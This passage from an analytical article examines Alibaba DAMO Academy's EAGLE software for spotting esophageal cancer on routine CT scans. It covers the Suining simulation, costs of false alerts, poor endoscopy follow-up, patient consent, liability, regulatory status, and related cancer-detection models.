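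### The Suining simulation

申 reports that EAGLE's team simulated the high-risk use in July 2023 in Suining, a city in Sichuan. In the simulation, everyone had a CT first, and EAGLE, in its high-sensitivity mode, selected people for endoscopy. The share of endoscopies that found a malignant lesion rose from 1.7% to 5.2%, or from one in 59 to one in 19.

The 1.7% is the share of people in the group who had a lesion, and the 5.2% is EAGLE's positive predictive value. An alert therefore raised the odds of a lesion about threefold, from 1:58 to 1:18. In the external validation, an alert raised the odds 60-fold. With the same increase in Suining, about half of the alerts there would have been true.

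A very low threshold could explain the gap. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that catches nearly every cancer and also flags 31% of healthy people gives the same threefold increase. The gap may also arise because the lesions counted as malignant in Suining included precancerous ones, which EAGLE often misses. The paper does not give the simulation's sensitivity, which would help to separate the two explanations.

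Without the sensitivity, the fall from 59 to 19 endoscopies per lesion found also doesn't show how many lesions the approach would miss. If EAGLE found all of them, it flagged about a third of the people. If it found only half, it flagged about a sixth. Doctors would still find one lesion for every 19 endoscopies, but half of the patients with lesions would go undiagnosed.

申 notes that the team added three of the simulated group's esophageal cancers by resampling older cases from existing patient records, so the group was also not a plain sample of Suining's residents. Both yields therefore depend partly on the study's design, and the effect could be large because malignant lesions are so rare.

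申 does not report the size of the group, so the numbers here are invented to show the scale. Suppose the group had 590 people, 10 of whom had a lesion, and EAGLE flagged 190 people, including all 10. Without the three added cancers, the yield would be 1.2% in the whole group and 3.7% among those flagged, and doctors would need 27 endoscopies per lesion instead of 19. If the group and the number flagged were half as large, with five lesions, removing the three would leave two, and doctors would need 46 endoscopies per lesion. The yield would still triple in both cases, but in the smaller group that result would depend on two people.

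The added cancers may also have been easier to find, since doctors had already diagnosed them, perhaps after symptoms appeared. If EAGLE flagged all three added cancers but missed some lesions in the screened residents, the simulation overstates the benefit of using EAGLE.

The starting yield of 1.7% is not implausible in itself. *Profiles and Findings of Population-Based Esophageal Cancer Screening With Endoscopy in China* pooled many programs and found cancer or a severe precancerous lesion in 1.03% of people examined in high-risk areas. Across all areas, the yield was 2.73% among people in their sixties. An older group could therefore reach 1.7% without any cases being added to it.

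EAGLE also has to do better than cheaper ways of choosing people for endoscopy, the simplest of which is age. In Chen and colleagues' data, starting at 50 instead of 40 would have avoided 40% of the endoscopies and missed 12% of the cancers and precancerous lesions. Another option is a risk score based on questionnaire answers, including age, sex, body mass index and family history. Researchers from the ESECC trial in Hua County built one, and *Cost-effectiveness of precision screening for esophageal cancer based on individualized risk stratification* gives its results at two cutoffs.

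| Method | Endoscopies avoided | Lesions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Start at age 50 instead of 40 | 40% | 12% |
| Risk score, low cutoff, age 60 and under | 27% | 0% |
| Risk score, high cutoff, age 60 and under | 70% | 20% |
| Risk score, low cutoff, over 60 | 9% | 0% |
| Risk score, high cutoff, over 60 | 40% | 20% |
| EAGLE in Suining | 67% if it missed nothing, more otherwise | not reported |

The risk score probably performs somewhat worse than these results suggest, because its developers built it from participants in the same trial. Still, it needs no scan, and it avoided about as many endoscopies in younger people as EAGLE may have avoided in Suining. A program could combine the two by giving a CT only to people with a high score. Whether this would help depends on how many lesions EAGLE misses in people the score correctly selected.

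### The price of a false alert and of a missed cancer

Guo Guangyu of DAMO Academy told 申 that a false positive may cost a patient more than 1,000 yuan for a further examination. *Cost-utility of endoscopic screening strategies for upper gastrointestinal cancer across China* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a screening endoscopy at 651 yuan, based on a survey in Shandong province and 2019 prices. Guo's figure is close to the price of an endoscopy with sedation.

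If everyone with an alert has an endoscopy, the endoscopy cost per cancer found is the price of one endoscopy divided by the positive predictive value. Liu and colleagues judged this cost against a benchmark of 70,653 yuan per additional year of life in full health, roughly China's yearly economic output per person. The last column of the table shows how much healthy life an average detection would have to add to justify the endoscopies at this benchmark. All rows use 1,000 yuan per endoscopy and the external validation figures, so the American rows reflect the lower disease rate but not the much higher American prices.

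| Group | Endoscopies per cancer found | Cost per cancer found | Healthy life needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk areas of China | 6 | 5,600 yuan | 1 month |
| Assumed example | 18 | 18,000 yuan | 3 months |
| United States, seven detectable years | 58 | 58,000 yuan | 10 months |
| United States, two detectable years | 199 | 199,000 yuan | 2.8 years |

A missed cancer can do far more harm than a false alert. Wang Qifeng told 申 that only about 10% to 15% of patients survive five years once the cancer has spread, whatever the treatment, compared with more than 95% when it is still in the mucosa. Later treatment also costs more: Liu and colleagues estimate 76,138 yuan for an advanced esophageal cancer and 44,891 yuan for an early one. The difference of about 31,000 yuan would pay for 31 unnecessary endoscopies at Guo's price.

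But an alert brings these gains only if it changes the patient's outcome. Suppose one detection in ten gives a patient five more healthy years and the other nine change nothing. The average gain of six months would justify the endoscopies in the high-risk areas and the assumed example, but not under either American estimate. In a country with a low rate of esophageal cancer, EAGLE would need a specificity much closer to the check-up figure, or hospitals would have to use it only for people with other risk factors.

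The calculation leaves out the cost of the software, the radiologist's time, the distress of people who wait for an endoscopy they did not need, and the limited number of endoscopists. The 1,500 false alerts in the assumed example would take 500 to 750 hours of endoscopy, at 20 to 30 minutes each. If half of China's roughly 100 million yearly non-contrast scans showed the chest, a specificity of 98.5% would produce about 750,000 false alerts a year, equal to 2.5% of the country's upper endoscopies. At 99.2%, the number would be about 400,000. China as a whole could probably handle the extra endoscopies in either case, but a rural county with one endoscopist might not be able to handle its share.

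## What happens after an alert

The cost estimates above assume that everyone with an alert has an endoscopy. EAGLE's prospective hospital test suggests that many people will not. In that test, the software read the scans of current patients and doctors acted on its alerts. Of the 16 people doctors advised to have an endoscopy, 13 did not have one.

### From the alert to the biopsy

If EAGLE flags the scan of the 60-year-old man with the cough, a radiologist opens it and looks at the part of the esophagus that the heat map highlights. A feeding tube or a hernia may explain the alert. An older scan helps, because a thick patch that has looked the same for years is unlikely to be cancer. If the radiologist is still suspicious, a specialist asks the man about swallowing and weight loss, checks that he is well enough for an endoscopy, and decides whether to advise one. He may refuse, or agree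 but not attend. If he has the endoscopy, the endoscopist takes tissue from anything abnormal, and a pathologist determines whether it is cancer. Wang Qifeng, quoted by 凤凰网科技, said EAGLE's role is to choose people for endoscopy, not to replace it.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a radiologist rejected more than half of the software's false alarms, but EAGLE is also meant to detect lesions that doctors can hardly see on a scan without dye. When the highlighted part of the esophageal wall looks normal, the radiologist can't tell a false alarm from an early tumor. Dismissing all such alerts would mean missing the tumors that are easiest to cure, but the review would be pointless if radiologists approved every one. A hospital could set a rule in advance, for example that a very high score leads to endoscopy even if the wall looks normal. The Chinese launch reports don't mention such a rule.

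### The prospective hospital test

申 gives the number of people who remained at each step of EAGLE's hospital test:

| Step | People remaining | People who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE raised an alert | 90 | – |
| Not already in care | 42 | 48 |
| Doctors advised endoscopy | 16 | 26 |
| Had the endoscopy | 3 | 13 |
| Had esophageal cancer | 1 | 2 |

The hospital was already investigating or treating 48 of the 90 people, so the alert probably made little difference to them. Some presumably had a known tumor, which would make the alert correct but useless. The software's benefit depends on the other 42 people.

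A team of doctors from several specialties advised 16 of these 42 patients to have an endoscopy. The paper doesn't explain why the team left out the other 26. Some may have had a recent endoscopy or been too frail for one, and others may have had scans that looked harmless. Only a recent endoscopy would give much assurance that a patient had no tumor.

Of the 16, only three (19%) had the examination. This low share may be normal for China. Fewer than 30% of Chinese patients follow a doctor's advice to have an endoscopy, according to Cheng Xiangdong of Zhejiang Cancer Hospital, quoted in VnExpress' *China's Alibaba unveils world's first AI tool for early stomach cancer detection*. Even if the rate were exactly 30%, about one in four groups of 16 would have three or fewer people who came. Besides the usual fear of the tube, many people in EAGLE's test had another reason to stay away, since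 they had presumably come to the hospital about something else and had no trouble swallowing.

Nobody knows how many of the 39 people without an endoscopy had cancer. If 6% of the 42 new alerts were correct, as assumed in the previous section's example, two or three of the people flagged had a tumor. Doctors found one, so one or two of the 39 may have had undiagnosed cancer. Following them for a few years would reveal most of these tumors, but the paper reports no follow-up results.

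One of the three endoscopies found cancer, but with so few procedures, the 95% confidence interval for the yield runs from under 1% to 91%. The three people were also not a random sample of those with alerts, because doctors had selected them and patients who already have some difficulty swallowing are probably more willing to come. Measuring a yield of about 10% to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 140 endoscopies, or more than 4,000 alerts at a rate of three endoscopies for every 90 alerts.

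申 doesn't report the stage of the one cancer or whether the patient had symptoms. If the tumor was advanced, or the patient was about to see a doctor for it anyway, the alert may have been of little benefit.

The test suggests that attendance matters more than any further improvement in the software. Suppose doctors advise endoscopy for every flagged person who has a tumor. Then

Share of tumors diagnosed = sensitivity × share of patients who have the endoscopy

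| Sensitivity | Share who have the endoscopy | Share of tumors diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 17% |
| 95% | 19% | 18% |
| 90% | 60% | 54% |

Patients with tumors may come for follow-up more often than others, which would make the first two results too low. Still, persuading more people to come would help far more than raising the sensitivity by five percentage points.

### Programs that track patients

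Lung specialists have faced this problem for years. About a third of chest CTs show a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, and over 95% of nodules are benign, according to *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) cites American studies in which two out of three patients with a nodule found by chance did not receive appropriate follow-up.

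McNulty describes a pilot program called PINPOINT, in which six hospitals in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Portugal tried to close this gap. They ran nodule-detection software on every chest CT, and radiologists decided under existing guidelines which nodules needed action. At each hospital, a designated staff member, the navigator, tracked referrals and follow-up appointments in a web-based program called a "virtual nodule clinic".

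Over an average of 14 months, the hospitals analyzed 114,644 scans from 65,344 patients. The software flagged 40,954 patients (63%), and radiologists sent only 619 of them to the virtual clinic. Ten of the 619 had lung cancer, all at an early stage. All six hospitals used the detection software throughout the pilot, but they used the virtual clinic less consistently, apparently because a service that calls patients is harder to maintain than image-marking software is to add. The 619 are therefore probably an undercount of the patients who needed follow-up.

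The other large program used chest X-rays. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania that ran software on X-rays taken for any reason, including injuries. Local radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel gave a further opinion on those the software had flagged. Patients with suspicious findings had a CT scan within 29 days of the X-ray and, where necessary, a biopsy. The program reviewed outcomes every month.

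| | PINPOINT | Chest X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Images analyzed | 114,644 CTs | 494,688 X-rays |
| Selected for follow-up | 619 patients | 4,288 examinations |
| Selected per hospital per month | about 7 | about 5 |
| Cancers found | 10 | 209 |
| Cancers per 100 selected | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The monthly figure for the X-ray program assumes that all 41 hospitals took part for the full 20 months. The two yields are hard to compare because CT can show much smaller nodules than an X-ray can, and small nodules are less likely to be cancer.

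Almost half of the X-ray patients with a new cancer were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age range for Czech lung cancer screening. Searching existing images can reach people a screening program would not invite. But only 44% of patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer had stage I to III disease, so most of the rest had presumably reached stage IV. Neither program had a control group, and doctors would have found some of these cancers without the software.

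EAGLE would produce a manageable number of alerts at hospitals like those in PINPOINT, which each scanned about 780 patients a month. At a false alarm rate between 0.8% and 1.5%, such a hospital would get six to 12 false alerts a month, about as many cases as its navigator already handled. But each alert would be harder to follow up than a small lung nodule, because the patient has to decide whether to have an endoscopy. A patient with a nodule can often wait a few months and have another CT.

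Good tracking can shorten delays. Geisinger, an American health system, refers patients with lung nodules detected by AI to a central tracking program. According to *Incidental Pulmonary Nodule (IPN) Programs Working Together with Lung Cancer Screening*, this cut the average time from finding a nodule to seeing a doctor from three months to nine days. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* describes commercial software that searches radiology reports for patients with nodules and flags missed appointments. Similar software would have listed the 13 people in EAGLE's test who did not have their endoscopy, but someone would still have had to call them. *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway* notes that following up chance findings requires more staff, training and equipment in clinics that are already overwhelmed.

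### When a radiologist finds a thick wall by chance

Doctors already have to decide what to do when a CT scan taken for another reason shows a thick esophageal wall. NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025) gives instructions for this in England's lung cancer screening program. It rates low-dose CT as moderately reliable for esophageal lesions. Radiologists should report any localized lesion or widespread thickening and refer the patient to a screening review meeting, where doctors look at earlier scans and the patient's history. The program refers patients directly to a cancer team if the scan clearly shows cancer, but those whose scans only suggest it first have further imaging and a review.

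The instructions set limits in millimeters for the aorta and lymph nodes, but no thickness above which an esophagus counts as abnormal. They also recommend keeping clinically significant incidental findings of all kinds below 8%. If the program added EAGLE and counted every alert, a false alarm rate of 1.5% would take up almost a fifth of that 8%.

The rules are looser elsewhere. Patel, Poonawala and colleagues (2020) note that the British Society of Gastroenterology lists abnormal CT findings as a reason for endoscopy. That criterion covers a thickened esophageal wall but doesn't set which patients should go first. European Lung Foundation's *Managing other findings in lung cancer screening* (2026) summarizes a survey of 147 radiologists in 25 European countries about 20 kinds of chance finding. For most of these findings, more than half of the radiologists had no rules on whether to report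 them. Even radiologists in the same country often gave different answers.

Studies disagree widely on what endoscopy finds in these patients. *Endoscopic Significance of Incidental Upper Gastrointestinal Wall Thickness Detected on Computed Tomography* (Idrees, Khan and Khan, 2024) reviews the records of 50 patients at two English hospitals, 43 with a thick esophagus and seven with a thick stomach. Four had cancer, 29 had a hernia or inflammation, six had Barrett's esophagus, and four had nothing wrong. The paper also cites an American study by Castillo and colleagues that left out patients with suspicious symptoms and found one cancer among 126 people.

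Two studies found high rates of esophageal cancer. Durmaz, Özgökçe and colleagues found it in 53 of 144 patients in Turkey (*The comparison of wall thickness of esophagus and gastroesophageal junction*, 2020). Ashmore, Hunter and colleagues found it in 21 of 67 patients referred to a specialist meeting because of a thick esophagus (*Significance of thickening of the upper gastrointestinal tract on cross sectional imaging*, 2022).

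| Study | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Castillo and colleagues | 126, no suspicious symptoms | 0.8% |
| Idrees and colleagues | 50, any symptoms | 8% |
| Ashmore and colleagues | 67, referred to specialists | 31% |
| Durmaz and colleagues | 144, Turkey | 37% |

Most of this range probably comes from how doctors selected the patients. Few patients will have cancer if radiologists report every slightly thick wall, but more will if specialists review mainly the cases that worried someone. People who have a CT for a cough and have no trouble swallowing most resemble Castillo and colleagues' patients, so a thick wall alone would rarely mean cancer in them. EAGLE's alerts should be right more often, since the software does not rely on thickness alone.

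Doctors also disagree about whom to examine. Idrees and colleagues recommend urgent endoscopy for patients with warning signs such as weight loss or anemia, and a case-by-case decision for the rest. In their study, three of the 13 patients with warning signs had cancer, compared with one of the 37 others. Leung, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *Endoscopic Evaluation of Radiologic Distal Esophageal Thickening*, recommend endoscopy even for people without risk factors. They studied 88 endoscopies at an American veterans' hospital and found that digestive symptoms and smoking did not predict which patients had cancer. Ashmore and colleagues would also examine everyone, partly because of the legal consequences of missing a cancer.

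Selecting patients for endoscopy by symptoms would defeat much of EAGLE's purpose, because doctors who refer only people with trouble swallowing will mostly find advanced cancers. Selecting by wall thickness has the same drawback. Durmaz and colleagues consider an uneven wall thicker than 13.5 millimeters highly suspicious, but early tumors would rarely be that thick. In Ashmore and colleagues' study, a cutoff of 20 millimeters would have missed 18 of the 50 cancers of the esophagus, stomach and duodenum.

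The English patients were far more willing to have an endoscopy than those in EAGLE's test. Of the 63 whose records Idrees and colleagues reviewed, only five missed their appointment or dropped out of follow-up. However, the review included only patients a doctor had already referred, so anyone who refused earlier would not be counted. Some patients also had symptoms they wanted explained.

### Consent to a search nobody asked for

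People invited to lung cancer screening can read about chance findings before they decide whether to join. Baldwin (2025), in *Experts agree how to manage incidental findings in lung cancer screening*, says the invitation should explain what the scan can and cannot find, which findings doctors may or may not pass on, and how reliable they are. A man with pneumonia whose CT is ordered by an emergency room doctor gets no such invitation, and he may be too ill to think about cancer screening.

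A patient could reasonably prefer not to have EAGLE check their scan, especially if they have a serious illness and would not want treatment for a second one. One could argue that the patient has already consented, because a radiologist reading a chest CT is supposed to look at the whole image and doesn't ask permission to notice a thick esophagus, and EAGLE would only do this more thoroughly. But EAGLE would also look for lesions that the radiologist would not have seen, and most of its alerts in ordinary patients would be false.

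Hospitals would have to ask patients whether they want this check before running the software, because asking after an alert would reveal that something may be wrong. Including a short notice and a chance to opt out with the CT appointment would cost little, though many people would not read it.

NHS England warns that patients have a legal right to see their records and may discover findings that their doctors considered too minor to mention. It wants programs to explain this in advance. If a hospital stored EAGLE's scores, a patient could find a borderline score years later and wonder why nobody had mentioned it. An alert may also cause distress. NHS England cites research that found temporary distress after unclear findings but no significant lasting effect on quality of life.

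### Responsibility for an unheeded alert

NHS England distinguishes two kinds of legal claim over chance findings. A patient may claim that doctors failed to report something harmful but treatable, or that they reported something harmless and the resulting tests caused injury. In the second case, the patient would have to show that the disclosure caused the harm. Following the written protocol makes a successful claim of either kind less likely.

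Software makes the first kind of claim easier to imagine. If EAGLE had flagged the old pneumonia scan of Wang's patient, the hospital would have had a dated record of the warning, and a doctor would have had to explain why nobody acted on it. There might have been a good reason, since most alerts are false. But fear of having to explain could lead doctors to refer every flagged patient, including those whose scans show an obvious benign cause. NHS England says concern about lawsuits can already lead doctors to report unimportant findings more often.

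A clear division of duties would help both patients and doctors. In the English program, one named radiologist in each area is responsible for how colleagues report incidental findings. A coordinator sends standard letters, and a responsible clinician or deputy handles the more complicated cases. For suspected esophageal cancer, the program must arrange the referral itself rather than leave it to the family doctor. These rules do not apply in China. They were also written for findings that a radiologist can see, so they do not specify who is responsible when the software flags an esophageal wall that looks normal to everyone.

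申 doesn't report whether the 13 people who did not have their endoscopy declined, forgot or never received a clear explanation. Patients may refuse, but a refusal means little unless they understood the advice. A hospital could tell these cases apart by recording what it told each patient and contacting those who miss their appointment.

### Payment and approval

The hospital or company that runs the software may not be the one that pays for its mistakes. NHS England says that following up chance findings in general costs money, and that another part of the health service may have to pay. In China, the patient may pay part of the bill, as in Guo Guangyu's estimate of the cost of a false alert. Charging people for an endoscopy they did not ask for gives them another reason to refuse, and a free examination might have brought back more than three of the 16.

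Reviewing scans and calling patients also costs money. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* found that automatically sending patients to a virtual clinic cost less than standard care. That result may not apply to EAGLE, because standard care for lung nodules already includes follow-up that software can make cheaper. Most people with an EAGLE alert would get no follow-up under standard care, so any service would be an added cost.

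As of December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have approved EAGLE. The September launch reports describe its test results and publication but mention no approval in China, the United States or Europe. Its pancreatic counterpart, PANDA, has a "breakthrough device" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, but this only speeds up the review, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Academy's Cancer Detector Becomes First AI Model to Get US FDA's*. An Alibaba announcement carried in WBOC's *Tech for Good* (2026) says the company has deployed its CT screening platform, but the announcement came two months before EAGLE's launch and does not show that EAGLE is licensed.

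In China, software that helps doctors make decisions generally falls into the highest of three risk classes if its algorithm is not yet well established. EAGLE would probably be in this class, which requires the most clinical evidence and approval from the national regulator. Analysts at the brokerage AVIC Securities, quoted in 张真's *AI医疗落地提速* (2026), argue that medical AI companies are now held back more by clinical evidence, regulatory status and payment than by the ability of their models. They also warn that a hospital's use of a product, or a company's own performance figures, is no substitute for a regulator's permission.

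## Checking one scan for several diseases

申 reports that DAMO Academy hopes hospitals will eventually check their existing chest and abdominal CTs for seven cancers: lung, liver, colorectal, stomach, esophageal, pancreatic and breast. 申 adds that one scan cannot cover all seven because chest and abdominal scans show different organs.

### What each scan shows

A chest CT covers the area from the base of the neck to just below the lungs. An abdominal CT starts around the diaphragm, the sheet of muscle under the lungs, and often continues through the pelvis.

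| Organ | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | whole | lowest part |
| Esophagus | nearly all | lower end |
| Breasts | most or all | little or nothing |
| Liver | upper part | whole |
| Stomach | upper part | whole |
| Pancreas | often only part | whole |
| Colon and rectum | a small part of the colon | whole, if the scan includes the pelvis |

A scan from neck to pelvis would include all seven organs, but it uses more radiation than a chest scan, and doctors order one mainly after serious injuries or to see how far a known cancer has spread. A hospital that relies on existing scans can therefore check most patients for only some of the seven cancers.

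Software can sometimes detect a tumor that lies partly or wholly outside the scan. Cao and colleagues ran PANDA, DAMO Academy's pancreatic cancer software, on chest CTs from 492 people, 63 of whom had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma. PANDA flagged 58 of the 63, although the scans did not cover the whole tumor in 67% of them. When the tumor was entirely outside the scan, PANDA still flagged 75% of the patients, using indirect signs such as a widened pancreatic duct. A tumor that blocks the duct widens it, and the widened part can extend into the scanned area. An early tumor that has not blocked the duct would not produce this sign.

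The bowel is harder to check on a chest scan because most of it lies well below the scanned area. The developers of COCA, the colorectal cancer model, also tested it on chest CTs from four centers, but AJMC gives no separate results for those scans.

### Calcium, bone and fat

Radiologists already use chest CTs to look for calcium in the heart's arteries, loss of bone density and fatty liver, examples that Arnon Makori gave Gefen. Without dye, all three are easier to see than an early esophageal tumor. Calcium absorbs X-rays strongly, so deposits in an artery appear as bright specks. A vertebra that has lost mineral looks darker than a healthy one.

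A fatty liver also looks darker, because fat is near −100 Hounsfield units. If healthy liver tissue measures 60 units and fat makes up a fifth of the organ, the average falls to

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−100) = 28

Noise hardly affects this measurement. Even if noise shifts each voxel by 32 units, as in the earlier example of a scan at a tenth of the standard dose, the average of 10,000 voxels is uncertain by only about 0.3 units.

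Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, developed a coronary calcium score that a radiologist can assign by eye. The radiologist grades each of four coronary arteries and adds the grades, for a maximum of 12. Software can now do this automatically. Claudia Henschke and David Yankelevitz, who run the hospital's lung screening research, point out that heart disease and chronic obstructive lung disease together cause more premature deaths worldwide than lung cancer. A high calcium score is easier to act on than an EAGLE alert because a doctor can often respond by treating cholesterol and blood pressure, without an invasive test.

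Henschke's team is also building software called AIRS that would compare a lung screening scan with the previous year's and set it aside if nothing has changed. The team aims to spare radiologists from reading 40% to 50% of scans. If that happens, nobody would see the wall of the esophagus starting to thicken on those scans, so other software would have to check the organs that AIRS doesn't.

### DAMO Academy's other models

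PANDA, published in 2023, uses three networks. The first finds the pancreas, the second looks for a lesion, and the third classifies the lesion as ductal adenocarcinoma or one of seven other types. In a test on 291 scans taken without dye, PANDA's sensitivity for ductal adenocarcinoma was 34 percentage points higher than the average of 33 radiologists who read the same scans. The third network is less reliable. At outside hospitals it classified the lesion correctly for 81% of patients who had one, but its accuracy averaged over the eight types was only 53%, because it did badly on some of the rarer types.

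Cao and colleagues then connected PANDA to the computer systems of a Shanghai hospital and ran it on the scans of 16,420 consecutive past patients. It found 42 of the 44 ductal adenocarcinomas, and 56% of its alerts for this cancer were correct. They expect about 10% to be correct in the general population, even for an upgraded version with 99.9% specificity, because pancreatic cancer is rarer there. They assume 13 cases per 100,000 adults, about one-twentieth of the rate among the hospital's patients.

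The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted PANDA breakthrough designation in April 2025. China has since made the approach part of a national research program on chronic diseases. PANDA also helped bring about EAGLE. Wang Qifeng told 申 that PANDA was the reason he joined the esophageal project, which began in 2022.

GRAPE, which DAMO Academy and Zhejiang Cancer Hospital published in 2025, is designed to detect stomach cancer. An earlier DAMO model by Yuan and colleagues shows one way to handle the stomach's change in shape with every meal. Their network learns eight general patterns of texture and shape, assigns each voxel to the patterns it fits, and uses these assignments to outline tumors and classify the patient. It detected six of ten T1 tumors, seven of nine T2 tumors and 32 of 34 T3 tumors. Like the esophageal programs, it was worse at detecting shallow tumors.

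GRAPE had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 96.8% in its first test, and 81.7% and 90.5% at outside hospitals, according to *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies*, a review of AI for stomach cancer. The same review reports that GRAPE found signs of cancer in seven patients on scans taken before their diagnosis. If these seven are among the 11 patients Daily Excelsior mentioned, GRAPE flagged 64% of the 11, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 89%.

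COCA, published in 2026, was trained with mixed supervision, which usually means that some scans come with a tumor outline and others only with a diagnosis. It outperformed radiologists most clearly in the rectum and the sigmoid colon, the part of the colon just before the rectum. These areas account for about 40% of colorectal cancers and are hard to assess on CT.

All three models have been tested on consecutive hospital patients. The last column is calculated from the other three columns, except for PANDA, where the number of cancers is known.

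| Model and patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were correct | Cancers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA, 16,420 patients | 95.5% | 99.8% | 56% | 3 |
| GRAPE, first regional hospital | 88.7% | 95.1% | 24.5% | 18 |
| GRAPE, second regional hospital | 91.9% | 86.1% | 17.7% | 31 |
| COCA, 18,419 patients | 86.6% | 99.8% | 63.4% | 4 |

In another group of 9,014 patients, COCA had a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 99.5%.

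The last column matters most for GRAPE. *Stratified management of residual gastric cancer risk after Helicobacter pylori eradication* compares GRAPE's yields of 24.5% and 17.7% with the 1.16% from traditional screening, and attributes the difference to the software. But the rate of stomach cancer at these two hospitals was already above 1.16% before GRAPE selected anyone. The paper also says GRAPE would send only about 6% of people for an endoscopy, compared with 20% to 25% for a questionnaire. The 6% figure fits the first hospital, but the reported accuracy at the second implies that GRAPE flagged about 16%.

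DAMO Academy has a model for aortic dissection, an emergency in which the inner layer of the aorta tears and blood forces its way between the layers of the wall. Doctors normally confirm the diagnosis with a contrast scan, because without dye the blood in the new channel looks the same as the blood in the old one. The patient can die within hours, so an alert is useful only if it reaches a doctor while the patient is still in the hospital. 申 lists the model among DAMO Academy's work but gives no figures for its accuracy.

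### General models and the AUC

Each of these models looks for disease in one organ. DAMO Academy told 澎湃新闻 that such a model typically takes two years to train, depends heavily on outlines drawn by doctors and cannot be transferred to another disease. A general model learns many diseases at once.

DAMO Academy published its own general model, RADAR, in September 2026 with a Zhejiang University hospital and others. RADAR reads abdominal CTs made with contrast dye and checks 18 organs and other structures for 146 conditions. According to *RADAR*, the developers' project summary, they trained the model on more than 400,000 scans, using radiologists' existing reports instead of manual outlines. The software separated the organs in each scan and matched each one with the part of the report that described it, which produced 15 million image-text pairs.

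In nearly 40,000 real examinations, RADAR had a mean AUC (area under the curve) of 0.913. The curve shows how sensitivity and false alarms both rise as the threshold falls, and the area under it summarizes performance at all thresholds. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

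Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who have a disease, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two who don't. If we pair each patient who has the disease with each who doesn't, the one with the disease scores higher in three of the four pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

A high AUC does not guarantee that software is good enough for screening, which needs a very high specificity. In the bell-curve model used earlier, where d is the distance between the scores of people with and without the disease,

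AUC = Φ(d/√2)

| AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Sensitivity at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.913 | 74% | 34% |
| 0.970 | 92% | 63% |
| 0.990 | 98% | 83% |

At a specificity of 99%, the software that scored 0.990 finds more than twice as many cases as RADAR, which scored 0.913. RADAR's score is an average over 146 conditions, so it probably detects some much better than others.

In a test of the broad task RADAR was built for, 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. RADAR's average performance was better than that of 23 of the radiologists and slightly worse than that of the other three, who were all senior. When the radiologists used the software, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 30.7% less time on each scan.

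However, RADAR could not replace EAGLE, partly because it reads a different kind of scan. It also learned from radiologists' reports, so it learned to find what radiologists noticed. If they missed an early tumor, the report describes a normal organ, and the model learns that such an organ is healthy. EAGLE and PANDA learned from biopsies and from outlines on clearer scans, so they could learn signs that radiologists don't normally see. DAMO Academy describes the two approaches as complementary, because single-disease models are more precise and general models cover more diseases.

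AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* describes Merlin, a model similar to RADAR. Its developers trained it on more than six million CT images, along with radiology reports and nearly two million diagnosis codes from patients' records, then tested it on over 44,000 scans from other sites.

OMAFound, which researchers at ShanghaiTech University published in February 2026, lies between the two approaches. It checks non-contrast chest CT scans for breast and lung cancer. According to ShanghaiTech University's *Professor Xuejun Qian's Team at the School of Biomedical Engineering* (2026), the team first trained it on more than 200,000 CT images without diagnoses, so that it learned what scans look like in general, and then on labeled scans. It estimates a risk for each organ and for the person as a whole, which a doctor could use to decide who needs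 further examination.

In a group of more than 20,000 people who had low-dose CT, the university reports that OMAFound had "detection accuracies" of 82.2% for breast cancer and 88.0% for lung cancer in women, and 86.1% for lung cancer in men. The university does not define the term. If 82.2% is the sensitivity, OMAFound found about four in five breast cancers. If it is the share of women whom the software classified correctly, nearly one in five got a wrong result, and most of those results would be false alarms because few women in such a group have breast cancer. OMAFound raised senior radiologists' sensitivity by an average of 38.9% for breast cancer but only 16.0% for lung cancer. The larger gain for breast cancer is plausible because radiologists already search chest CTs for lung tumors but rarely for breast tumors.

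### How false alerts add up

Suppose a hospital runs seven programs on the same scan, each with a specificity of 99%. A healthy person gets no alert only if all seven programs are right. If their errors are independent, the share of healthy people with at least one false alert is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

If seven programs checked the scans of 100,000 healthy people, about 6,800 people would get at least one false alert, compared with 1,000 for a single program. Each of the seven would need a specificity of about 99.86% to keep that number at 1,000.

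In practice, the programs' errors are unlikely to be independent. A blurred scan, a metal implant or an unusual body shape could cause errors in several programs at once. Fewer people would then get a false alert, because some would get several. If all seven programs gave false alerts for exactly the same people, only 1% would be affected. The table shows two cases in between, with invented numbers. In every row, each program has an overall specificity of 99%.

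| How errors overlap | Healthy people with at least one false alert |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6.8% |
| 5% of people have a difficult scan, with a 10% false alarm rate per program | 6.1% |
| 2% of people have a very difficult scan, with a 40% false alarm rate per program | 3.3% |
| Every program errs on the same people | 1% |

Every row has a total of 7,000 false alerts per 100,000 people, so overlap reduces the work of checking them only if one examination can resolve several alerts. An endoscopy can check the esophagus and stomach together, but not the pancreas or colon.

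Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. If no one got more than one false alert, 7% would get one, barely more than the 6.8% expected if errors are independent. Assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

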